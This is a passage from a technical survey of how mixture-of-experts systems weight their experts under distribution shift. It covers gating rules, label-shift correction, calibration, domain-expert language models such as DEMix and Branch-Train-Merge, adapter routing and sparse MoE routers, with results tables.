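With two labels, this rule depends only on the two most extreme experts. Suppose nine experts give "paraphrase" a probability of 0.9 and one gives it 0.05. Averaging them with equal weights gives "paraphrase" a probability of 0.815. The worst-case rule compares 0.05 for "paraphrase" with 0.1 for "not a paraphrase" and picks the latter. This helps if the nine share a broken shortcut but hurts if the tenth expert is wrong. In the example with A, B and C, the worst-case rule picks the wrong label because A is more confident than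 the other two.

Both arguments assume that some mixture of the experts is right. If every expert uses the broken shortcut, no choice of weights will help.

### Accuracy before and after the shift

Honda and colleagues tested the rules on three tasks and chose all settings using only familiar data. Each task has separate test data on which the usual shortcut fails. MNLI is paired with HANS, and QQP, a dataset of possible paraphrases, is paired with PAWS. The shortcut for both is to rely on words the two sentences share. The FEVER task is to judge whether evidence supports a claim, and in its two Symmetric sets, certain phrases in the claim no longer predict the label. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

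| Test set | Single BERT model | Learned weights | Equal weights | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, original | 84.4% | 84.4% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| HANS, shifted | 55.2% | 59.4% | 63.6% | 67.2% |
| QQP, original | 91.5% | 91.4% | 89.1% | 83.8% |
| PAWS, shifted | 36.7% | 34.9% | 47.0% | 55.7% |
| FEVER, original | 86.7% | 87.0% | 87.6% | 85.3% |
| Symmetric 1, shifted | 58.5% | 58.9% | 62.2% | 61.8% |
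| Symmetric 2, shifted | 65.1% | 65.5% | 68.2% | 67.4% |

The three ways of weighting use the same trained experts, so differences in their results come from the weights. Equal weights beat the learned weights on all four shifted sets, by 2.7 to 12.1 points. The worst-case rule does even better on HANS and PAWS but loses more accuracy on the original data. Results on the shifted sets vary a lot between runs, and on PAWS both replacement rules have a standard deviation of more than 8 points.

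Random guessing would score 50% on PAWS. The learned gate scores far below that, equal weights slightly below, and the worst-case rule slightly above. Replacing the learned weights mostly stops the system from being systematically wrong on PAWS, but doesn't make it good at the task.

Whether replacing the learned weights improves overall performance depends on the share of inputs that come from the shifted distribution. On QQP, equal weights score 2.3 points lower than the learned weights on familiar pairs and 12.1 points higher on shifted ones, so they do better overall if more than 16% of inputs are shifted. The worst-case rule does better than the learned weights if more than 27% are shifted. On MNLI, the thresholds are 25% for equal weights and 30% for the worst-case rule.

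Honda and colleagues suggest using the similarity penalty, which requires no labels, to decide when to switch. Its value rose from 0.02 on MNLI to 0.63 on HANS, and from 0.003 on QQP to 0.33 on PAWS, but it fell on the shifted FEVER sets. A high value means the inputs in a batch go to the same experts. A batch containing only pairs with many shared words could produce a high value even if the shortcut still worked, so the penalty can't show whether the labels have changed.

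Equal weights sometimes lowered accuracy on HANS. With DeBERTa, a larger language model, they lowered it from 66.3% to 60.8%, while the worst-case rule raised it to 74.4%. With BERT and twice the chosen penalty strength, equal weights lowered accuracy from 60.3% to 57.0%. Another method, which trains one model to rely less on shortcuts, matched equal weights on HANS with 63.7% and did not lose accuracy on MNLI, but it scored only 31.0% on PAWS.

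### How errors from different shortcuts cancel

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) explains how averaging can produce a correct answer from two wrong ones. Suppose two models classify dogs, cows and camels. Both use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other the fur. In training, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. The test image shows a brown dog on grass.

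| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Uses shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Equal average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Averaging the models gives the right answer even though each model is wrong, because they give the dog similar scores but each gives its highest score to a different wrong class. An oracle that picks one model would therefore fail. The dog has the highest combined score only if both weights are between 1/3 and 2/3, so a gate that gives either model a weight of 0.7 gets the image wrong.

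Lin and colleagues extend this to models that share no features and each learn two stable features and three shortcuts. Ignoring ties, a single model picks a given wrong class only if all three of its shortcuts point to that class. The average of two models picks it only if at least five of their six shortcuts point to it. If each shortcut independently points to that class with probability 0.3, the chance of picking it is 2.7% for one model and at most 1.1% for the average.

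The argument assumes that the models rely on largely different shortcuts, which fail independently, and that each model has also learned some stable features. If one model has learned none, averaging can be worse than using the better model alone. The models must also be about equally confident. In the animal example, if one model's scores were more than twice as large, its wrong class would win despite the equal weights.

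To test the idea, Lin and colleagues added 32 coloured patches to images of handwritten digits. Each patch's colour predicted the digit perfectly in training but often failed in testing. Under the mildest shift, two networks that differed only in their random starting parameters scored 71.1% and 71.8%, while averaging the two networks gave 78.6%. Under the strongest shift, the networks scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and averaging them gave 29.3%. With only one patch, both networks learned the same shortcut, and averaging them helped little.

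This kind of cancellation cannot explain the result on PAWS, because PAWS has only two labels. As with the Amazon reviews, if all the experts agree on an answer, no weighting can change it. So whenever equal weights corrected the learned gate's answer on PAWS, at least one expert must already have been right, and the gate had given it too little weight.

### Correcting the gate when group proportions change

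Equal weights discard everything the gate has learned. If only the proportions of hidden groups change, it is possible to correct the weights instead. Suppose expert k specialises in group k, and wₖ(x) is the probability that x came from that group. As with known sources, this weight is proportional to the group's share of the training data, p_old(k), times the group's density at x. If only the shares change, the density cancels when we divide the new weight by the old one, which leaves

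w′ₖ(x) ∝ wₖ(x) p_new(k) / p_old(k)

Suppose the gate gives the experts for groups 1 and 2 weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and then group 1's share of the data falls from 80% to 20% while group 2's rises from 20% to 80%. The corrected scores are 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15 and 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.09 and 0.91. The change is large because the input was already evidence for group 2, since the gate gave group 1 a weight of only 0.6 when it made up 80% of the training data.

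The correction works only if the gate's weights are accurate probabilities. If an overconfident gate had given the first expert 0.99, the corrected weight would still be 0.86. The relation between inputs and labels within each group must also stay the same, and every group in the new data must have appeared in the training data.

The new shares are usually unknown, but they can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. Suppose a classifier assigns 90% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 to group 1, and it assigns 34% of the new inputs to group 1. If q is group 1's new share, then 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.34, so q = 0.2. Lipton and co-authors introduced this method, Black Box Shift Estimation, in 2018. It becomes unreliable when the classifier can barely distinguish the groups. If the two rates were 55% and 45%, an error of one percentage point in the observed share would change the estimate of q by ten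 points, compared with 1.4 points in the example above.

The method cannot detect every shortcut shift. If a shortcut works for one group of inputs and fails for another, but the inputs look the same in both groups, a change in the groups' shares is undetectable from unlabelled data.

Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, apply the correction when the groups are unrecorded even in training. They use a proxy, a recorded variable that depends on the group. In a task of predicting employment, for example, disability is the hidden group, and the proxies are public insurance and independent living. A network learns to predict the proxy S from x through a small number of groups:

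P(S|x) = Σₖ P(S|k) wₖ(x)

The weights wₖ(x) then serve as the gate, and each group gets its own expert. Different groupings can predict the proxy equally well, so Prashant and colleagues add a regularising term to the loss and assume that every group has some inputs that clearly belong to it. They also assume that the proxy depends on x only through the group. Unlabelled data from several sources with different group shares can replace the proxy. At test time, the method estimates the new group shares from the inputs and needs no proxy.

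The tests used US census data. In the employment, insurance and commuting tasks, the shares of the two groups changed from 95% and 5% to 5% and 95%. In the income and moving tasks, the hidden group was where the person lived, and the mix of places also changed.

| Prediction task | Ordinary single model | Best of seven comparison methods | Corrected mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 67.0% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
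| Income | 80.5% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| Moved in the past year | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.8% |
| Public health insurance | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Commute over 20 minutes | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |

The gain over the best comparison method was under one point on two tasks and 9.6 points on the commuting task, which used an artificially generated proxy. None of the comparison methods was the same mixture with uncorrected or equal weights, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the correction.

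### Calibration after a shift

Changed proportions can also make a system's probabilities misleading. A model is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift* (Wong, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) proves that calibrated experts are enough to keep a hard-routed system calibrated under a broad class of shifts, but not enough to keep a soft-routed one calibrated.

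With hard routing, each prediction comes from one expert. If expert A's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time on the inputs it receives, and B's do too, sending more inputs to B changes neither frequency. The system stays calibrated as long as the outcome frequency stays the same for each combination of chosen expert and stated probability. A broken shortcut violates this condition because the expert remains confident while its predictions fail. A change in the mix of hidden groups among the inputs one expert receives can also violate it.

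Soft routing can hide errors that cancel in the training data. Suppose experts A and B both predict 60% on three equally common kinds of input:

| Kind of input | Weight on A | Weight on B | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 70% |

The blend predicts 60% for both kinds of input, and the event happens 60% of the time overall, so the blend is calibrated. Each expert is also calibrated when each input counts in proportion to that expert's weight on it. If the new data contain only the second kind of input, the blend still predicts 60%, but the event happens 40% of the time. Wong and colleagues prove that a soft-routed system stays calibrated under every such change only if its prediction already matches the event's frequency for each combination of weights and expert predictions separately.

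When calibrated experts disagree on inputs they share, the blend cannot be exactly calibrated even in training. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and let f(x) be the blend's prediction. If the experts are calibrated, the average of y f(x) equals the average of Σₖ wₖ(x) fₖ(x)². If the blend is also calibrated, this must equal the average of f(x)², which happens only if all the experts with positive weight agree.

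Wong and colleagues tested soft-routed systems with four experts. The table shows calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) on ambiguous images, online comments that mention demographic groups, and PACS sketches held out from training.

| System | Ambiguous images | Comments | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.276 | 0.105 | 0.217 |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.281 | 0.108 | 0.183 |
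| Mixture with each expert calibrated | 0.262 | 0.101 | 0.190 |
| Mixture with robust training | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.033 |

Calibrating each expert separately helped little, as the theory suggests. But the single network, which has no gate, had similar errors, so blending is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors. Robust training, which gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss, helped much more, but it lowered accuracy on held-out art paintings from 76.7% to 69.2%. None of the systems used hard routing, so the experiments do not test the theory's more favourable prediction for hard routing.

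The gate can still affect calibration in larger models. In *Variational Routing* (2026), a Bayesian router reduced the calibration error of the language model Granite-MoE from 0.252 to 0.015, although the test used familiar questions.

### Using more experts when the gate is unsure

A router can also reduce the risk of a wrong assignment by running more experts on uncertain inputs. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (Saliencro, Desai and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CARE, for language models with 16 small add-on experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), CARE adds experts in order of weight, largest first, until their combined weight reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, two experts are enough if the largest weights are 0.7 and 0.2, while more evenly spread weights require more experts, up to a limit of eight. If the chosen experts' outputs differ enough,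 CARE adds up to two more within that limit. The researchers set the threshold so that CARE uses an average of four experts per token.

CARE was 53.7% accurate on the original inputs, compared with 52.8% for a router that always used four experts. On harder and more ambiguous inputs, the scores were 53.1% and 50.3%, so CARE's advantage grew from 0.9 to 2.8 points. Saliencro and colleagues attribute the larger advantage to flatter weights on the shifted inputs, which lead CARE to use more experts where the model's uncertainty is highest.

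This is weak evidence, because other results in the same paper look implausible. The comparison method DoRA beats another, LoRA, by exactly 0.6 points in all 24 reported comparisons on individual benchmarks. Separate training runs would almost never produce such a constant difference.

CARE also depends on the gate becoming less certain on unfamiliar inputs. The linear softmax gates described earlier become more certain far from their training data, and Honda and colleagues' gate concentrated its weight on a few experts on HANS and PAWS. In such cases CARE would start with few experts and add more only if they disagreed.

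## Language models trained on separate kinds of text

Most of the gates described so far had to learn which inputs suit which expert. When the experts are language models, the membership weights can be set without training a gate, because each expert can assign a probability to any text. An expert trained on court opinions usually assigns a new court opinion a higher probability than an expert trained on product reviews does, and that difference is evidence about which expert to use.

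*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, with feedforward layers, which process each position separately. DEMix replaces every feedforward layer with eight versions, called experts, one for each of eight domains: newswire, computer science papers, court opinions, medical papers, web pages, news articles, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. All domains share the other layers. During training, the known source of each document determines which expert processes it, so a court opinion changes only the legal expert and the shared layers.

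### Weights from Bayes' rule

At test time the source may be unknown, or may match none of the eight domains. DEMix then blends the experts' predictions for the next token. The weight wⱼ on expert j is the domain posterior, the probability that the text belongs to domain j given what has appeared so far. By Bayes' rule,

wⱼ = p(text so far | j) p(j) / Σᵢ p(text so far | i) p(i)

Here p(text so far | j) is the product of the probabilities that expert j gave to each token as it appeared, and p(j) is the prior probability of domain j.

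Suppose there are two experts, one legal and one trained on Reddit, with equal priors, and the text begins "The court held".

| Token | Probability from legal expert | Probability from Reddit expert | Legal expert's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| court | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.76 |
| held | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

After "held", the legal expert has given the text 16 times the probability that the Reddit expert has, so its weight is 16/17. If the next word is "that", and the legal expert gives it a probability of 0.6 and the Reddit expert 0.3, the blend gives it 0.58. Equal weights would give it 0.45.

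Under this rule, the product of the blended token probabilities is Σⱼ p(j) p(whole text | j), so the blend's total log loss exceeds expert j's by at most log(1/p(j)). With eight experts and equal priors, that bound is about 2.1 nats for the entire text, whereas a blend with fixed equal weights can exceed an expert's loss by up to 2.1 nats on every token.

Gururangan and colleagues tried three priors. The uniform prior assigns equal probability to all eight domains. The updating prior is a moving average of the posteriors from earlier test sequences, weighted toward the most recent. The cached prior is the same kind of average, computed in advance from 100 sequences of the test domain (102,400 tokens) and then frozen. In the example, with a cached prior of 0.9 for the legal domain, the legal expert's weight would be 0.88 after "The" and 0.99 after "held".

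### Results on eight new domains

The new domains were language-processing papers, breaking news, commercial contracts, COVID-19 papers, computer code, old books, tweets and restaurant reviews. The table shows average perplexity, which is e raised to the average log loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The sizes are the number of parameters each graphics processor held during training.

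| Method | 125 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model (no experts) | 25.9 | 17.8 |
| Dense model, equal data from each domain | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| Best single expert for each new domain | 28.8 | 21.1 |
| Simple average of the eight experts | 27.2 | 20.1 |
| Domain posterior, uniform prior | 24.5 | 18.7 |
| Domain posterior, updating prior | 21.9 | 17.1 |
| Domain posterior, cached prior | 21.4 | 17.0 |

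The simple average beat the best single expert, even though Gururangan and colleagues picked that expert separately for each domain after seeing the results. Weighting the experts by the posterior improved on the simple average, from 20.1 to 17.0 with the larger model. But its advantage over a dense model trained on balanced data shrank from 3.9 points at the smaller size to 0.1 at the larger one, and it requires running all eight experts.

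The cached prior also requires a sample of text from the new distribution before the test, though the sample needs no labels. The updating prior needs no sample and scored almost as well, but it assumes that successive test sequences come from the same source.

The perplexity gap between the priors is larger than the formula allows. By the guarantee above, replacing the uniform prior with any other can reduce the log loss of a 1,024-token sequence by at most 2.1, or about 0.2% in perplexity. The reported reduction with the larger model is 9%. The weights in the experiments therefore probably responded to the current text much less than the formula implies, which would give the prior more influence.

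Several of the new domains were close to old ones. Most of the weight for the language-processing papers went to the computer science expert, and most of the weight for the restaurant reviews went to the experts on product reviews, web pages and Reddit. Computer code had no obvious match among the old domains, and most of its weight went to the web expert, whose training data were the most varied. The largest improvement over dense models was on tweets, which account for much of the average improvement.

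Blending experts also helped on text from the training domains. On Reddit comments, the larger model had a perplexity of 30.6 when it used only the Reddit expert, worse than the dense model's 28.4. With the cached prior, the Reddit expert had about 80% of the weight and the web and news experts had most of the rest, and perplexity fell to 28.1. Reddit users write about many subjects, so experts from other domains are often useful.

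### Fully separate models

*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) removes the shared layers. It trains one seed model on mixed data, then copies it once per domain and trains each copy separately. The copies exchange no information during this second stage, so groups with little hardware can train them at different times. At test time, the system blends the copies' predictions using the domain posterior with a cached prior.

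The table shows average perplexity on the same two sets of domains, using 1.3-billion-parameter experts. All the systems had the same number of training updates.

| System | Training domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| Single dense model | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| DEMix | 13.7 | 17.6 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| Eight models trained on random splits of the data | 17.4 | 20.4 |
| Branch-Train-Merge, parameters averaged equally | 18.0 | 19.5 |

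When the training text was split at random, the ensemble did worse than a single model, so the benefit does not come simply from having eight models. Li and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's members made the same errors. Changing the training objective may not be an easy substitute for splitting the data by domain. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tried to make the members of language-model ensembles differ by penalising similar representations or outputs, or by giving extra weight to selected tokens. On out-of-distribution text, none of these methods improved significantly on ensembles of models trained in the ordinary way.

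The last row of the table covers averaging the experts' parameters into one model, which takes less compute than averaging their predictions. With equal weights, this model did worse than the dense one on both sets of domains. Weights from the domain posterior lowered its perplexity to 13.4 on the training domains, and it also beat the dense model on the new ones. The choice of weights had a large effect here, but it may not have the same effect when predictions are averaged, because averaging parameters can damage a model in ways that averaging predictions cannot. Li and colleagues found that parameter averaging failed completely, with perplexities in the thousands, when the experts did not start from a trained seed model.

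With 64 experts, the posterior for a new domain usually put most of its weight on a few. For film reviews from the website IMDB, the expert on film and television reviews had a weight of 0.66. For documents in TeX, a typesetting language, the expert on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, had a weight of 0.64. Congressional bills had no close match, and their three highest weights added up to only 0.45. Using the eight experts with the highest weights worked almost as well as using all 64.

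### Weights from distance

Both methods need labelled sources for training and, with a cached prior, a sample of each test domain. Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, removed both requirements with a method called c-BTM. It represents each document by its word frequencies, with more weight on rarer words, and compresses these into 100 numbers. It then groups the documents into clusters of equal size and trains one expert per cluster. At test time, it computes the same representation for the text so far and sets

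wⱼ ∝ exp(−dⱼ² / T)

where dⱼ is the distance to the centre of cluster j and T is a temperature that controls how sharp the weights are. If two squared distances are 0.2 and 0.3, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 0.1, but 0.52 and 0.48 at T = 1. Top-k routing saves computation here because the weights are known before any expert runs, whereas the domain posterior needs every expert to read the text first.

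The formula is a Gaussian gate with equal widths, so it has the weakness described earlier. It can give extreme weights even to text that is far from every centre.

The next table shows perplexity on held-out web pages for a system with 32 experts. A dense model with the same training budget scored 13.82.

| Temperature | Top expert only | Top 4 experts | All 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.55 | 13.45 | 13.45 |
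| 0.1 | 13.55 | 13.05 | 13.01 |
| 1 | 13.55 | 13.49 | 15.04 |

Flat weights over all 32 experts did clearly worse than the dense model, while a moderate blend beat the single nearest expert by about half a point. At T = 1, keeping only the top four experts avoided most of the drop in performance. The test pages came from the same web crawl as the training data, so these results show how sharp the weights should be on text similar to the training data.

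The researchers also compared distance with each expert's accuracy on the task. They tested 16 experts trained on web pages on six text-classification tasks, such as identifying news topics and hateful tweets. Each prompt contained eight solved examples. In one alternative to distance, the researchers hid the answer to one of these examples at a time, measured each expert's accuracy on the hidden answers, and applied a softmax to the accuracies. In another, they did the same with eight additional labelled examples.

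| Basis for the weights | Top expert only | Top 4 experts | All 16 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to cluster centres | 65.4% | 68.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the examples in the prompt | 68.1% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| Accuracy on eight additional examples | 70.7% | 71.9% | 70.6% |

A dense model the size of one expert averaged 66.2%. Another rule updates the weights after each test question, but its published scores are unusable because the results for individual tasks are identical to those in the last row of the table and do not match the rule's own averages.

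Using measured accuracy helped most when the system could run only one expert, with a gain of 5.3 points over the distance rule. With all 16 experts, the three rules were within a point of one another. Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so a plain softmax cannot give one expert more than 2.7 times the weight of another, and these weights were probably close to equal. The gain from labelled examples therefore seems to come mostly from leaving out unsuitable experts rather than from the exact weights of the rest.

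### Twenty-one adapters and ten new websites

Holtermann, Frohmann and colleagues (2024), in *What the Weight?!*, tested weighting rules on text from unfamiliar websites. Their experts were adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into a frozen language model. They trained one adapter on each of 21 websites and tested combinations on ten others, using five rules:

- Equal weights ignore the new website.
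- Sentence similarity compares embeddings of 100 passages from the new website with embeddings of 100 passages from each training website.
- Word similarity makes the same comparison using word frequencies, with more weight on rarer words.
- The entropy rule favours the adapters whose predictions on the new text are most certain.
- The domain posterior follows DEMix and Branch-Train-Merge.

The four learned rules set the weights using unlabelled text from the new website, then keep them fixed for all text from that site. The table shows the perplexity from blending the predictions of all 21 adapters, which are inserted into the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

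| Rule | Reuters | TripAdvisor | Medical library (NCBI) | Average of ten websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 16.4 | 33.8 | 18.0 | 22.95 |
| Sentence similarity | 16.1 | 32.4 | 17.2 | 22.53 |
| Word similarity | 16.1 | 33.4 | 17.5 | 22.71 |
| Entropy | 16.4 | 33.8 | 18.0 | 23.00 |
| Domain posterior | 16.6 | 33.6 | 18.1 | 23.13 |

Sentence similarity beat equal weights on nine of the ten websites, but by only 2% on average. The domain posterior was worse than equal weights on eight of them. Holtermann and colleagues conclude that the number of adapters matters more than their weights, which fits the c-BTM results on classification. Their similarity rules needed much less computation than the entropy rule because they compare texts without running the adapters.

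### Why the domain posterior helped in one study and not the other

In DEMix, replacing equal weights with the domain posterior and a cached prior reduced average perplexity by 15%. With the 21 adapters, replacing equal weights with the posterior increased it by almost 1%. One direct reason, shown in the papers, is that the posterior weights favoured a few experts in DEMix but were close to equal for the adapters, so they barely changed the blend. The reason the adapter weights were so close to equal is less certain.

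One possible cause is how the likelihood is defined. DEMix defines it over all the text so far, whereas Holtermann and colleagues use only the probability of the last token in each sequence. Suppose one adapter's log loss is 0.05 lower than another's on every token. If the two start with equal priors, one token raises the better adapter's weight from 0.50 to only 0.51. Over 1,000 tokens the difference adds up to 50, and the better adapter gets practically all the weight.

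The last-token rule may not explain why the results differed, because the earlier experiments may also have relied on only a few tokens. Holtermann and colleagues present their rule as following the two earlier studies, and the large gap between priors in DEMix suggests that its weights did not use the full likelihood either.

The experts may also have been too similar. Every adapter modified the same frozen GPT-2, and several of the training websites covered news or technology. DEMix's experts, by contrast, made up all the feedforward layers and learned from sources as different as court opinions and Reddit. When experts make similar predictions, even the best weights improve little on equal ones, as Wright and Augenstein suspected for their review classifiers. The 2% gain from the best rule fits this account, but other weights might have done better than those from any of the five rules.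 Computing the full likelihood for the same 21 adapters would help distinguish the two explanations.

In DEMix, the prior is fixed, but the posterior can still change with each text. Holtermann and colleagues instead fix the final weights for a whole website, so on TripAdvisor, a hotel review and a forum post about flights get the same weights.

### Agreement with the best expert, again

In *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing*, Lovett, Lim and Vosoughi (2026) set the weights before training any expert. They give each prompt and each of seven experts a position in a space with seven dimensions, one for each of seven safety benchmarks on topics such as privacy, jailbreaks and hallucination. To calculate an expert's share of a prompt, they apply a decreasing function to the distance between the two, then divide the result by the sum of that function over all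 experts.

An algorithm treats the experts as players in a game and moves each expert's position in the direction that increases that expert's total share. When one region is crowded, an expert can increase its share by moving away if influence falls steeply enough with distance. The shares then determine how much each expert learns from each prompt and serve as the membership weights at test time. The experts are LoRA adapters, which add small trainable matrices to the weights of a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

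On held-out prompts, the expert with the largest share had the lowest loss about 90% of the time, compared with 15% after the researchers shuffled the shares among prompts. They also combined the same frozen experts in different ways. Relative to a single adapter trained on all the data, the game's weights reduced log loss by 0.109 per token, while equal weights reduced it by 0.066. Equal averaging therefore accounts for about 60% of the gain and the game's weights for the rest. Assigning the weights to the wrong experts increased the loss by 0.067, and picking one expert at random increased it by 0.414.

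The game itself may not be essential. When Lovett and colleagues placed the experts by soft clustering instead, the results were about the same.

They also fitted several gates to the losses of frozen experts in a variant that derives the seven dimensions from clusters instead of benchmark labels. For each gate, the table shows how often the expert it weighted most was the best one, the log loss from using only that expert, and the log loss from blending the experts according to the gate's weights.

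| Gate | Agreement with best expert | Loss, top expert only | Loss, blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game's shares, no fitting | 82.3% | 1.922 | 1.903 |
| Gaussian | 84.4% | 1.915 | 1.898 |
| Softmax over all experts | 82.7% | 1.920 | 1.900 |
| Top-1 | 84.6% | 1.914 | 1.914 |
| Top-2 | 37.5% | 2.125 | 2.084 |
| Oracle | 100% | 1.885 | 1.885 |

The top-1 gate agreed with the oracle slightly more often than any other gate, but its final loss was higher than that of all three gates that blend every expert. Its choices were as good as the Gaussian gate's, since its loss was as low when each gate used only its top expert. Its final loss was higher because it had no second expert to reduce the effect of a wrong choice. The top-2 gate also blends experts, but it had the highest loss because it usually picked the wrong one.

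The agreement is high partly because the loss covers the text of the prompt as well as the response, and 47% of the training records contain only a prompt. An expert can therefore have the lowest loss because it predicts the wording of its own benchmark well, even if it would not give the best answer. The positions of test prompts also helped define the space. When the researchers rebuilt the space from training prompts only, the gain from using one expert fell by about 8%.

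On seven unseen datasets of the same kinds as the training benchmarks, the game's blend had a lower loss over the full text than the single adapter. On the responses alone, neither this blend nor one with a trained gate did better than the single adapter. On school mathematics problems, which were further from the training data, the game's blend answered 41% correctly and the single adapter 21%, but every system had lost much of the original model's mathematical ability during training on the safety data. The difference shows that the blend lost less of an old skill, and is not evidence that it found a suitable expert for a new task.

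### Adding and removing experts

No choice of weights can supply knowledge that all the experts lack. Gururangan and colleagues extended DEMix by training one more expert for each of the eight new domains, starting from a copy of the existing expert with the highest posterior weight. Training each new expert took up to an hour on eight graphics processors. With the larger model, average perplexity on those domains fell 4.5 points, from 17.0 to 12.5, compared with the 3.1 points gained by replacing equal weights with the posterior. The original model was left unchanged, so performance on the original domains did not suffer.

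Removing an expert takes away most of what the system learned from that expert's domain. In the smaller DEMix model, removal raised average perplexity on the affected domain from 18.2 to 28.5, close to the 30.6 of a model trained without that domain. The shared layers may still retain some information about the domain. Branch-Train-Merge has no shared layers, so deleting an expert removes everything learned from its data, unless the seed model was also trained on that data.

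FlexOlmo (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) applies this approach to organisations that cannot share their data. Each organisation trains an expert alongside a frozen copy of the same public model, which keeps the experts compatible. The experts then become parts of one mixture without joint training on the private data, and an organisation can later withdraw its expert.

A fixed gate also makes it possible to repair a single expert. Lovett and colleagues' training data included unsafe responses, and their system complied with 51% of the harmful requests in a standard test. The gate sent 94% of these requests to one expert. Retraining that expert on safe responses cut compliance to 2% and barely changed how well the system followed ordinary instructions. Training a different expert on the same responses had no effect.

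Routing among adapters in public LoRA collections is harder, because different people may have trained them and the original data may be unavailable. Arrow, a method from 2024, needs only the adapters' weights. It finds the direction in the model's internal representation that each adapter amplifies most, then sends each token to the adapters whose directions match it best. With PHATGOOSE, introduced in *Learning to Route Among Specialized Experts for Zero-Shot Generalization*, each contributor finishes an adapter and then trains a small gate on the same data. The method routes each token by comparing the gates' scores. Both methods can route a task that no adapter was trained on, but their scores measure how well a token matches an adapter or its training data, and a good match doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

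## Routers inside sparse mixture-of-experts language models

DEMix and Branch-Train-Merge give each expert its own kind of text. Most large mixture-of-experts language models instead learn how to divide the work during training. Every layer has a router that learns together with the experts and assigns each token to experts separately. These models are sparse because only a few experts run for each token. The design goes back to *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), and open-weight model families such as Qwen3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3 now use it.

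### Top-k routing in one layer

As in DEMix, the experts take the place of a transformer's feedforward layers. Let x be a token's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the network. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix to get a score sᵢ for each of N experts. The k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer's output is

h = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), with gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

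Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and both sums cover only the k chosen experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 such layers, each with 128 experts, 8 of which run for each token. Each layer has about 1.4 trillion possible sets of 8 experts. Only 3.3 billion of the model's 30.5 billion parameters are active for any token.

The router is the linear softmax gate of 1991 with most of its membership weights set to zero. Transformers usually rescale the hidden state to a standard size before the router, so the scores can't keep growing as they did in the earlier example with a single input. But an unfamiliar hidden state can still point in a direction that was absent from training.

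Unlike the experts in the previous sections, these experts also make no predictions of their own. Each one outputs a vector, and later layers turn the combined result into a prediction. No expert has its own source of text, so a token's source doesn't determine which experts should process it. The right experts can only be the set that leads to the lowest loss.

### What the experts specialise in

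The training loss does not refer to subject matter. A comma in a court opinion may need much the same processing as a comma in a recipe, and if so, sending both to the same experts does not make the model's predictions worse. According to *RouterInterp* (2026), the developers of Mixtral, an earlier sparse model, looked for experts that specialized in sources such as scientific papers or computer code. They found little difference between sources and concluded that routing followed syntax more than topic. *RouterInterp* repeats this kind of measurement and finds that most experts receive tokens from each source at or below that source's rate in the whole collection.

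A token's path through many layers can reveal more than any single expert. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) traces 500 occurrences of the colon token through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons in Python code, colons that introduce a phrase and colons in clock times follow visibly different paths. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts perform narrow tasks, some of which occur mainly in one field. For example, one expert in OLMoE responds to patent and legal citations.

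Routers send very different kinds of text to different experts. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, recorded which of the 256 experts in each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran on Wikipedia articles and on Python code. The 64 experts most used for Wikipedia and the 64 most used for code overlapped by 16%, less than the 25% expected by chance. On code, the 128 experts most used for code carried 81% of the routing weight, while the 128 most used for Wikipedia carried 38%. Removing the half of the experts least used for Wikipedia would therefore remove those that carry most of the routing weight on code.

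### What load balancing adds

In these models, the expert collapse described earlier also wastes hardware, because the experts often sit on different processors and the busiest one holds up the rest. Developers usually guard against it with a load-balancing loss:

N Σᵢ fᵢ pᵢ

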